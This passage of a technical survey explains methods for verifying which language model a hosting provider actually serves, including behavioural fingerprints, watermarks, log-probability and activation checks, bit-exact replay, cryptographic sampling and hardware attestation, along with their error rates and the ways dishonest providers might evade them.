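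To build the library of signatures, the researchers put the eight questions to 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. They then trained a small neural network to turn each set of eight answers into a signature, a list of 384 numbers, so that signatures from the same model lie close together. To identify an endpoint, the verifier asks it the same questions and looks up the nearest signature in the library. Adding a new model doesn't require retraining the network.

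A version of the network that chose among the 42 models was right 95% of the time. The signature version scored 91%, or 81% for models in the library that it had not been trained on. The 81% figure matters most in practice because developers release new models all the time. The network did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B.

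Some signature in the library will always be the closest match, even when the endpoint runs a model that isn't in the library. The verifier therefore needs a rule for answering "unknown". Pasquini and colleagues trained a second classifier to decide whether a set of answers was too far from everything in the library, and it was correct in about 82% of cases. An investigator who skips this step and names the closest public model could accuse a company that has nothing to do with the case.

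Sometimes the investigator has saved text but can no longer query the model that produced it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* shows that ordinary text can be enough to identify the model if there are few candidates. A classifier picked the right source among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek 97.1% of the time. It relied largely on the models' choice of words, and the patterns survived rewriting and translation.

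### Asking a model what it is

The simplest probe is to ask the model its name. Of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested, only one, an early Mistral 7B, gave its exact version. Several gave the name of another developer's model. SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, identified itself as GPT-3, and one of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models identified itself as GPT-4. Newer models still make this mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

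The name a model gives for itself is weak evidence of which model it is. Providers can supply the name in the system prompt, and according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the chat websites for the models it studied all appear to do so. A dishonest provider can use one line of the system prompt to make a different model give the expected name. Genuine models also give wrong names, since a model learns what to say about itself partly from its training text, which often includes text that other models wrote.

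In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) measured how often models claim in the first person to be another model. They hid the question of the model's identity in puzzles, stories and pictures, and asked up to three follow-up questions if the model gave an evasive answer. The rate was 82% for MiniMax-M2.5 and close to zero for GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast. It fell from 74% to 14% between two successive versions of Qwen and from 61% to 11% between two of Kimi. The prompts were designed to elicit these errors, so ordinary users will see fewer of them.

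A wrong answer can still help identify a model. If a model's output reliably names OpenAI as its developer, the verifier can record that answer in the library without treating it as true. In the LLMmap experiments, "Who created you?" was the most consistent question of its kind.

### Random numbers that aren't random

A model's biases when asked for something random can also serve as a fingerprint. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and coin flips in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The ten tasks in four languages gave 40 sets of answers per model. Collecting them took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

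Bruckner compares two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the 40 sets. For two distributions of answers $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out the answers are. Two models that never give the same answer score 1, and two identical distributions score 0. If one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 otherwise, the score is about 0.31. In the data, two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.14 and answers from two different models by 0.46.

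The verifier accepts a claim if the distance is below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the test wrongly rejected honest endpoints as often as it wrongly accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3%. Using only eight of the 40 sets, or about 120 one-word answers, raised them to 10.6%. These rates are low for an inexpensive test but too high to support an accusation. If one endpoint in twenty ran the wrong model, about 60% of the endpoints that failed the test at the 7.3% error rate would be honest.

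These results are also close to a best case, because each honest trial compared two halves of the same collection, gathered at the same time. The same model sometimes looked like a different one when another company served it. Of 34 pairs in which two companies served the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The method also needs an immediate answer, so Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off.

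The same distances give clues about ancestry. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about as close as two samples from the same model. That is a good reason to ask Writer how it built the model, but it doesn't show whether Palmyra is Qwen or a derivative of it.

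### Which tool the model picks

Many applications now use a model as an agent that acts through tools such as a calendar or an email account. When the model calls a tool, the endpoint may return only a structured instruction, with no prose to test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's choice of tool as the fingerprint.

In one probe, the user asks for a team meeting on Thursday at 2pm. The model can call `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` or `book_calendar_event`, which have identical descriptions and appear in a new random order each time, so any steady preference must come from the model or from instructions the provider has added. Answering without a tool and making a garbled tool call also count as outcomes. A standard audit sends 20 such probes 50 times each and costs well under a dollar.

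Let $\varphi_{k,a}$ be the share of all requests that used probe $k$ and ended in outcome $a$. The test adds up the squared differences between the reference $R$ and the suspect endpoint $S$:

$$T = \sum_k \sum_a \left(\varphi^R_{k,a} - \varphi^S_{k,a}\right)^2$$

This applies the MMD test from the previous section to tool choices, shuffling separately within each probe. The verifier needs labelled samples of the claimed model, but if the model is closed and the suspect is a reseller, these can come from the developer's endpoint.

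Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried the test on 36 checkpoints (saved versions of models) with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. It distinguished all 630 pairs and never rejected a model compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI models. The MMD test on text and the ranking test also distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints, which makes that result less impressive.

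AgentProv's advantage appears when the provider adds a system prompt. The researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only the instructions in front of them, so every rejection was a false alarm about the model:

| Added instructions | AgentProv | MMD test on text | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
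| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety policy | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent framework | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The paper's headline false-positive rates, 7% for AgentProv, 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the ranking test, come from the first three rows. AgentProv's 7% is one false alarm in 15 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 30%. Adding the other two rows, which the paper reports in an appendix, brings AgentProv's total to 3 false alarms in 27 trials. That is still clearly better than the text tests, but two of the three false alarms came from agent-framework instructions, which a provider of agents might well use.

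Hidden instructions seem fairly common. A provider usually reports how many tokens it processed, so the verifier can compare that number with its own token count for the message it sent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found that 44% departed from the model's official template. Nine had a constant surplus of between one and 25 tokens. This check takes almost no extra work, and a verifier should probably run it before trusting any text test.

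AgentProv accepted seven of nine live endpoints, while the ranking test accepted two and the MMD test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. The researchers suggest that AgentProv correctly ignored hidden prompts and template changes, but it may also have missed changes to the models themselves. In a separate experiment, it accepted a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model that the ranking and MMD tests both rejected. The tests split the same way on a live endpoint serving a Qwen model with no sign of a hidden prompt, which is the pattern a heavily quantized copy would produce.

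Mixed routing is a bigger weakness. The test did not detect the substitution when the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-5.4. The paper presents this as a limit on how much a dishonest provider can gain, since it must still serve the real model for the rest, but most customers would judge the result less favourably.

Attempts to imitate the genuine model worked only partly. System prompts that described or gave examples of its preferences did not defeat the test. A small Qwen model fine-tuned to copy the tool choices of a larger one passed on the 48 probes it had trained on but failed on 12 new ones, so a verifier should keep some probes private and replace them regularly.

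It isn't entirely clear what the test measures. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say it is essential to use tool names that plausibly appeared in the models' training data, because the fingerprint is supposed to be a learned preference for those names. But when they replaced every name with a random string, the test still distinguished the models in all 66 pairs they tried, so familiar names can't fully explain the result.

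### The working habits of coding agents

A coding agent leaves much more to observe. It is a model inside a harness, the software that lets it read files, edit code and run tests. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) took published records of ten agents fixing software bugs and reduced each to a sequence of actions. From these sequences, a classifier matched new records to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

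Some of this accuracy came from recognising the harness, since each agent was a particular model in a particular harness. The same model in two harnesses had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.533, close to the average of 0.518 between different generations of one model family in this study. A verifier who doesn't know which harness is in use can easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model.

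*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the verifier run the harness. Its method, LIDAR, assumes the verifier controls the computer, the code to be fixed and the record of what happens, while the provider controls everything beyond the network connection. The provider may know the probes and the scoring method. It can swap the model, add instructions and rewrite messages, but it can't change the verifier's records.

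The probes are three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One asks the agent to fix a bug, and its second version also tells the agent to run the tests. In the second version of another, the first test run fails with a temporary error, to see whether the agent retries, investigates or changes the code. The second version of the last task includes an outdated test that contradicts the user's instructions. The six runs make one sample, which LIDAR turns into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit.

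The library holds 15 samples per model for each harness. To score a new sample $x$ against model $c$, LIDAR computes

$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{e^{-d_1^2/2t} + e^{-d_2^2/2t} + \dots + e^{-d_n^2/2t}}{n}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of library samples for the model, $d_1$ is the distance from $x$ to a point based on the first sample (and so on up to $d_n$), and $t$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The distance gives less weight to behaviours that vary a lot between runs of the same model. The model with the highest score becomes the candidate, and a second classifier decides whether to accept it. The possible verdicts are that the sample supports the provider's claim, contradicts it, or comes from an unknown model.

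The 24 models tested are unusually current and include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. When the right model was always in the library, LIDAR identified it 91.4%, 98.9% and 96.3% of the time in the three harnesses. The best competing method scored between 67% and 81%. LLMmap scored 45% to 57%, far below the 95% reported in its own paper, so accuracy on direct questions evidently doesn't carry over to agents.

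The results were worse when the model might be missing from the library. Depending on the harness, LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from models in the library, so an honest provider would fail to get its claim confirmed about a quarter of the time. It also wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of samples from models outside the library to a model in it. The test used only four outside models, but they were related to models in the library, which made it hard and realistic. A stricter setting cut the wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but LIDAR then confirmed only 59% of samples from models in the library.

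Wang, Xie and colleagues say that their verdicts "provide behavioral evidence, not remote attestation". A match doesn't prove that two models share the same weights, and it doesn't authenticate the path between the customer and the model. An "unknown" verdict means only that no library model fits well enough. The researchers also did not test a provider that fine-tunes a model to imitate another's behaviour, or one that recognises audit tasks and sends them to the genuine model. The second omission is serious because every audit uses the same three small tasks, and the threat model allows the provider to know them.

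### Marks that the owner plants in advance

The fingerprints described so far arise by accident, but a model's owner can also plant one before release. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the owner fine-tunes the model to give a chosen response whenever a secret key appears in the prompt. If a suspect endpoint gives that response to the key, the match is hard to explain by chance. The method worked on 11 models without affecting their normal behaviour, and the fingerprint survived further fine-tuning.

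An owner looking for stolen copies wants that durability, but it prevents the mark from identifying a specific version. The original responds to the key, and a quantized copy or a product that another company fine-tuned from it should too. A customer who paid for the original would learn only that the endpoint runs that model or one derived from it. The customer would also need the key from the owner, who can't publish it without letting providers detect and block it.

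A missing mark also proves little. *Fingerprint Vector* (2024) points out that models derived before the owner planted the mark never receive it, and that fine-tuning can weaken or erase it.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner's software leaves in everything a model writes, by using a secret key to nudge the model towards certain words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) shows that a second model trained on such text picks up traces of the pattern. In one set-up, the traces were detectable when only 1% of the training text carried the watermark, with a probability of less than one in 100,000 of arising by chance. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that detection takes about 1,000 queries when the tester can't see inside the second model. Detecting these traces shows that one model learned from another's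 writing, though the two may have no weights in common.

Researchers can also test whether one model derives from another without planting anything in the original. *SeedPrints* uses small biases that come from a model's random initial weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests black-box fingerprints on a benchmark of 149 model instances, measuring how well they separate a model's derivatives from unrelated models. A fingerprint that does well on this benchmark treats a fine-tuned derivative as a match, so it can't confirm an exact version either.

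### When the library misleads

Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. This practice, called distillation, can make the smaller model behave similarly to the larger one. Oderinwale compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding model that other developers had built on Qwen and trained on Claude's outputs. The divergence between the two was 0.25, about half that between other pairs. An investigator whose library contained Claude but not the Qwen-based model could easily name the wrong company. AgentProv found the same effect in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which clustered together whether they were built on Qwen or Llama.

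Further training can also hide a model's ancestry. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3 and says so, but in Bruckner's data it is closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

If a developer updates a model but keeps its name, an honest reseller will stop matching the old fingerprint, and the verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the reseller cheated. Bruckner says that verifiers must refresh their references, but he measured stability only over a short period, so his data don't show how often. LIDAR's library takes more work to maintain because each new model needs 90 coding runs per harness, and the researchers have not shown that a fingerprint still matches after the harness itself is updated.

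A verifier can't collect reference samples from a closed model after its developer has withdrawn it. An investigator trying to identify the model behind last spring's answers therefore needs samples of the candidate models that someone collected and dated at the time. Collecting one-word answers would have cost about 21 cents per model.

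## Checking the numbers behind an answer

A model's text output leaves out most of what the model computed. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, but the customer receives only one token. A verifier who can see some of those scores, or work out what they should have been, may need only a few tokens to find a change that tests on text miss. Some methods that use the scores can also check one particular answer rather than a provider's average behaviour.

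Log-probabilities are the simplest of these numbers. In an invented example, a customer asks for the capital of Australia. The genuine model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and a cheaper copy gives it 0.87, so the log-probabilities are $\ln 0.90 = -0.105$ and $\ln 0.87 = -0.139$. Both models usually answer "Canberra", so a verifier who sees only the word would need to ask more than 800 times to have a good chance of telling them apart. A verifier who sees the log-probability would need to ask only once, if an honest provider always reported exactly −0.105.

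For a longer answer, a verifier who holds the weights can run the whole text through the reference model and compare the model's log-probabilities with the provider's, token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, LOGIC, in which the provider reports the top 20 log-probabilities at a sample of positions. If the provider reports none, the verifier can still calculate the text's cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability the reference model assigns to its tokens. Text from a quantized model tends to have higher cross-entropy, but a provider can easily offset this by lowering the sampling temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B to 0.89, its average cross-entropy returned to the genuine model's level and detection fell almost to chance.

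### Why honest numbers differ

An honest provider won't report exactly −0.105 every time, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model adds thousands of numbers for each value it computes, and different hardware and software add them in different orders.

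Chance explains less of the variation in a model's numbers than one might expect. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics processor gave identical results down to the last bit. On a live service, the number of requests in a batch varies with demand, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the software splits up each sum.

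The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. *Sable* (2026) points out that a single changed choice alters every later token. In another Thinking Machines experiment, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. A verifier therefore feeds the provider's own tokens to the reference model and compares the numbers at each position, rather than generating a new answer to compare with the provider's.

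Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ranked the causes roughly by size. Numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the software for the attention step (in which the model relates tokens to one another), the type of processor, and smaller factors such as batch size. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's software for its processors, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

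The verifier therefore has to allow a tolerance. If machines running the claimed model could shift the figure for "Canberra" by 0.05, the verifier would have to accept shifts of that size, and the cheaper copy, which is only 0.034 away, would pass. Averaging over many tokens helps if the noise cancels out and the effect of the substitution doesn't.

The verifier also has to decide which set-ups count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and the numbers changed about as much as when they stored the model's working memory at eight bits. They left Hugging Face out of the honest group in their main results because including it would have hidden the eight-bit change. A host that uses Hugging Face's software in good faith might therefore fail the test.

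A tolerance also gives a dishonest provider room to alter the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested this with small, carefully chosen changes to a model's internal values. Some changes stayed within the tolerance at 16-bit precision, but at 32-bit precision the errors in honest runs were far smaller than the smallest successful change, so a verifier could set a tolerance between the two.

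### TOPLOC

A model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, carry more information than log-probabilities, but there are far too many of them to send. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), from the company Prime Intellect, compresses them into a short record that tolerates rounding errors. The record covers only the largest values in the last layer, because small values often come from two large numbers that nearly cancel, which makes them much more sensitive to rounding.

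The procedure has four steps:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider picks out the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes their positions.
2. The provider finds the polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with the positions as $x$ and the values as $y$. It works in whole numbers with a fixed modulus, which avoids further rounding. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and the complete record is 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for Llama 3.1 8B would take 262,000 bytes.
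3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the reference model and finds its own 128 largest values.
4. The verifier reads the provider's values off the polynomial at those positions and compares the two sets. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 90 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents agree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median, on a scale of 128 steps.

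The verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating.

Ong and colleagues generated 2,000 answers with each of four models and checked them against all four. Every answer passed against the model that generated it and failed against the other three. With 2,000 answers per model, the false-positive rate could still be about 0.15%. The test also caught every run with a hidden system prompt, including a short one that told the model to praise tacos. Honest answers still passed when the provider and verifier used different processors or attention software. They never had more than 28 mismatched exponents, so the limit of 90 looks generous.

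The result for precision is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The check caught every 16-bit computation that a provider presented as 32-bit, but it accepted every 32-bit computation presented as 16-bit. This error is harmless, since nobody saves money by computing more precisely than promised. Eight-bit computation presented as 16-bit is more worrying. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between the two and thought a verifier might need the same hardware and attention software as the provider to tell them apart.

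To check an answer with TOPLOC, a verifier needs the model's weights, the complete input, including any system prompt, and a record that the provider must attach to each answer. An investigator who has kept all three could check an old answer long after the provider has changed its service.

The record doesn't show which model generated the text. A provider can generate an answer with a small model, run the finished text through the genuine model once, and produce a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues say that such records prove that a computation can be reconstructed, but not that the model generated the text. The provider still has to run the genuine model, but processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so the provider could save most of the cost.

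### Replaying the random choices

A verifier can close this gap by predicting which token the provider should have chosen. The randomness in a model's answers comes from a program that generates numbers from a starting value, the seed, and anyone who runs the program with the same seed gets the same numbers.

Karvonen and colleagues use this in a test called Token-DiFR. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

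$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise the seed produces, and $T$ is the temperature. The verifier computes the same totals from the reference model. If the verifier chooses token $\hat{t}$ and the provider returned $t^*$, the test records the gap $z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$, which is zero when the tokens match.

Suppose the scores for "tea" and "coffee" are 2.0 and 1.6, the noise is 0.3 and 1.1, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the provider should return "coffee". If it returns "tea" instead, this test records a gap of 0.4. A test on text alone couldn't flag the error, because "tea" is the more likely word. Rounding errors rarely produce gaps that large, and in the experiments more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's prediction exactly.

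Most tokens also match when the provider makes a small change to the model, so the verifier has to add up the differences over many tokens. On the two 8-billion-parameter models tested, the verifier usually needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a 4-bit copy and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect 8-bit working memory. The test also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, a change that Zhu and colleagues' text tests often missed.

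The paper's headline figure for 4-bit copies is an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the chance that a dishonest batch scores higher than an honest one. For Qwen3-30B, the figure fell to 0.977 when the researchers counted only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%, and it reached 1.000 only with 1,000 tokens. When honest runs from different processors were pooled, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

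A companion test, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared seed. The provider and verifier multiply the activations by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful, and compare the results. The test needed only two to four tokens to detect a 4-bit copy, and the provider sent 25% to 75% less data than with TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But like TOPLOC, it checks only that the genuine model processed the text.

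Token-DiFR requires the verifier to have the model's weights and the provider to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it picks tokens. But at temperature zero there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so anyone with the weights of a public model can run the test without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts. Groq's results were consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertised, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the eight-bit service it advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference, so the scores don't show that either had changed the weights.

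A dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all. A more basic difficulty is that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the full input or the seed, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. The developer has all three and can use these tests to find faults in its own service. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone found it.

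### Matching every bit

A verifier that could reproduce the provider's rounding errors wouldn't need a tolerance. Providers can make those errors easier to reproduce by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs across two machines with Nvidia's H100 processor in which every hash of the prompt, scores and tokens matched. An older A100 gave scores that differed by about one part in ten million, enough to change the hash, so a verifier using this method needs the same type of processor as the provider.

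Cankaya argues that providers don't have to change their software, since ordinary inference is already repeatable if the verifier knows the conditions it ran under. The provider would record the type of processor, the exact weights it deployed, how it divided the work between processors, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. It would also save a hash of one late activation. The verifier would then recompute the activation, hash it, and check whether the hashes match.

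The verifier can even use a different processor. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia processors on an ordinary CPU. It exactly reproduced all 71 million values from the attention step of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens of input. *Hawkeye* (2026) also aims to let an auditor repeat a computation despite the quirks of the original hardware.

Requiring an exact match leaves a dishonest provider far less room to cheat than any tolerance does, since even an unreported software change can show up in the last digits. The method doesn't yet cover everything providers run. The CPU program imitates only Nvidia hardware and doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. A few programs for quantized models add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so those runs can't be repeated exactly even with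 a full record of the set-up. Cankaya found this problem in Kimi-K2-Thinking.

### Following a random path through the network

In all these methods the verifier has to run the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, let a verifier with neither the weights nor the hardware check a small part of the calculation. A neural network computes each activation from activations in the layer before it:

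$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

The $w_{ij}$ are weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Anyone who knows the numbers on the right can check the one on the left.

A trusted party first publishes a commitment to the genuine weights, a short value that binds the provider to them without revealing them. For each answer, the provider commits to the full list of activations. The verifier then picks a random output value and asks for the numbers needed to check it. Next it picks one of the activations that fed into that value, checks it, and continues back to the input. The commitments stop the provider from changing any number after learning which values will be checked.

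Checking isolated activations works less well because the early layers of similar models are nearly identical. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with its base model and found an average mismatch of about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. A path from output to input always crosses the late layers, where the models differ most.

Anchuri and colleagues then tried to forge the activations. On a three-layer network for classifying irises, activations produced by optimisation passed the last layer's check 79% of the time at a tolerance of 0.001, but none passed in all three layers at once. The same kind of attack on Llama 2 produced no mismatch below 0.373 over about 3.5 million paths. In another attack, they swapped the model's most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to fit, which left mismatches of at least 0.031. They acknowledge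 that stronger attacks may exist, and their method has no proof of security against a provider that forges activations freely.

If a provider falsifies one activation in a layer of $N$, a random path can catch it only by passing through that activation, which happens with probability $1/N$. In a layer of 4,096, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths to have a 95% chance of catching the change. This weakness matters most when a provider wants to alter an answer. A provider that wants to save money gains little from it, because the other activations still have to fit the genuine weights, and computing them probably takes about as much computation as running the model honestly.

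The provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations of Llama 2 7B, while zkLLM, a full cryptographic proof, takes 388 seconds. The sampled proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also discloses the weights and activations along the path, so frequent audits would gradually reveal parts of a closed model.

### Hiding the test inside the question

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for services that can run a model on an encrypted prompt. The customer hides three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random places in the prompt and arranges the input so that they don't affect the answer. The provider returns the model's scores for every position. The customer decrypts them and compares the sentinels' scores with a list that a trusted party computed in advance from the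 public weights. The provider can't treat the sentinels differently because it can't tell which tokens they are.

The comparison adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. The table's first row gives the largest difference in honest runs, and the other rows give the smallest difference for each change.

| What the provider ran | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The right model with other batch sizes | 4 | 11 |
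| The model after one step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| An 8-bit copy | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. The gap between honest runs and fine-tuned models is large, but the honest runs differed only in batch size. An honest provider using a different processor might exceed 20, although its value would have to be far higher to resemble that of even a lightly fine-tuned model.

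A provider can cheat by processing only some of the tokens. If it skips half of them at random, it still processes all three sentinels, and so passes, about one time in eight. If it skips a single token in a prompt of 100, it passes 97% of the time but saves almost no computation. A second version of the method adds one of 100 possible noise patterns to the rest of the prompt and checks that a small program can recognise the pattern at every position in the output. The program is about 99% accurate. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at one or more positions in 72% of 128-token prompts, so the verifier would have to accept some mismatches.

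Encryption also makes the service very slow. The second version took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama 2 7B and 38 minutes to produce 100. That is about 15 times faster than zkLLM but far too slow for a chatbot. The encryption system in this comparison splits the work between two parties, and the guarantee no longer holds if they collude.

### How many answers to check

A verifier rarely needs to check everything. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a provider's answers is false, and the verifier picks $n$ at random and checks them perfectly. Each check misses with probability $1-f$, so the chance of at least one catch is

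$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the answers are false, checking 299 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The provider's total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number checked, so 299 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. Cankaya estimates that a few dozen ordinary CPUs could recompute 3,200 answers of typical length from a large model per day, even after allowing for the extra computation needed to imitate another processor.

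Real checks sometimes flag honest answers, and the same formula gives the chance of this happening at least once. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 299 checks have a 95% chance of flagging at least one answer from an honest provider. To keep that chance at 5%, the check can wrongly flag at most about one honest answer in 5,800. A verifier with a less accurate test has to recheck each alarm or wait for several before acting on them.

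The formula also holds only if the provider can't predict which answers the verifier will check. If it can, the share of false answers among the checked ones may be zero, in which case more checks don't help, as with text audits. The same problem arises within a single answer. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that a provider that knows which layers the verifier will inspect can tamper with the others.

The usual remedy is to make the provider commit to a record for every answer before the verifier picks a sample to check. Ong and colleagues propose paying providers for valid records and penalising them for invalid ones, so that cheating on any answer is a risk. Unlike a text audit, the check doesn't have to be disguised, because the provider learns of it only after committing to its records.

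The verifier, or a source that the provider can't influence, should make the random choice. Some systems derive it from the provider's own commitment so that anyone can check the result later. A provider can then secretly keep making new commitments until it gets a sample that misses its false work. Song allows for up to $2^{64}$ such attempts. Five random checks would normally have a 97% chance of catching a provider that falsifies half of the computation, but to withstand that many attempts, Song's system makes 105 in each of three categories. It gives no guarantee against a provider that falsifies less than half. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 checks in total and about 6.6 times as much work for the proof.

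## Asking the hardware what it has loaded

A verifier who can't trust the provider's claims may be able to rely on its processor instead. Cai and colleagues recommend a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's own operating system can't access. The processor can sign a report, called an attestation, on the software it loaded there. The verifier compares hashes, much as an investigator with the model file would, so the check doesn't require a tolerance for small differences.

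### From start-up to encrypted channel

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protection built into AMD's server processors, describes most of the process. The protected area is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the physical one. A complete check has six steps, and skipping any of them gives a dishonest provider a chance to cheat.

1. The processor starts the virtual machine with its memory encrypted under a key that the host's software never sees. Without this protection, an administrator could change the software after the check.
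2. A small security processor measures the starting software one page of memory at a time. After page $i$ the measurement is $m_i = H(m_{i-1}, H(\text{page}_i), a_i, \dots)$, where $H$ is a hash function, $a_i$ is the page's address, and the dots stand for its type and permissions. Changing one byte, or loading the pages in another order, changes the final value. Without a measurement, the report would show only that a genuine AMD chip was running something.
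3. The measured software checks the hash of the model's weights as it loads them. Without this step, the provider can load any model it likes.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the processor signs a report that contains it. Otherwise the provider could save a report from a day when it ran the right model and send it out for months.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. AMD's root key vouches for a key for each processor family, which vouches for a key unique to one chip and its firmware version. The verifier needs its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because someone who controls the network could supply a fake one.
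6. The virtual machine creates an encryption key and puts the key's hash in the report, and the verifier encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of that key can read them. Without this link, a provider could keep one honest machine to produce reports and answer its customers from a cheaper one.

Besides checking the signature, the verifier has to read the report, which is about a kilobyte long, and confirm that the measurement is the expected one, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is recent enough to lack known flaws.

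### The weights arrive after the measurement

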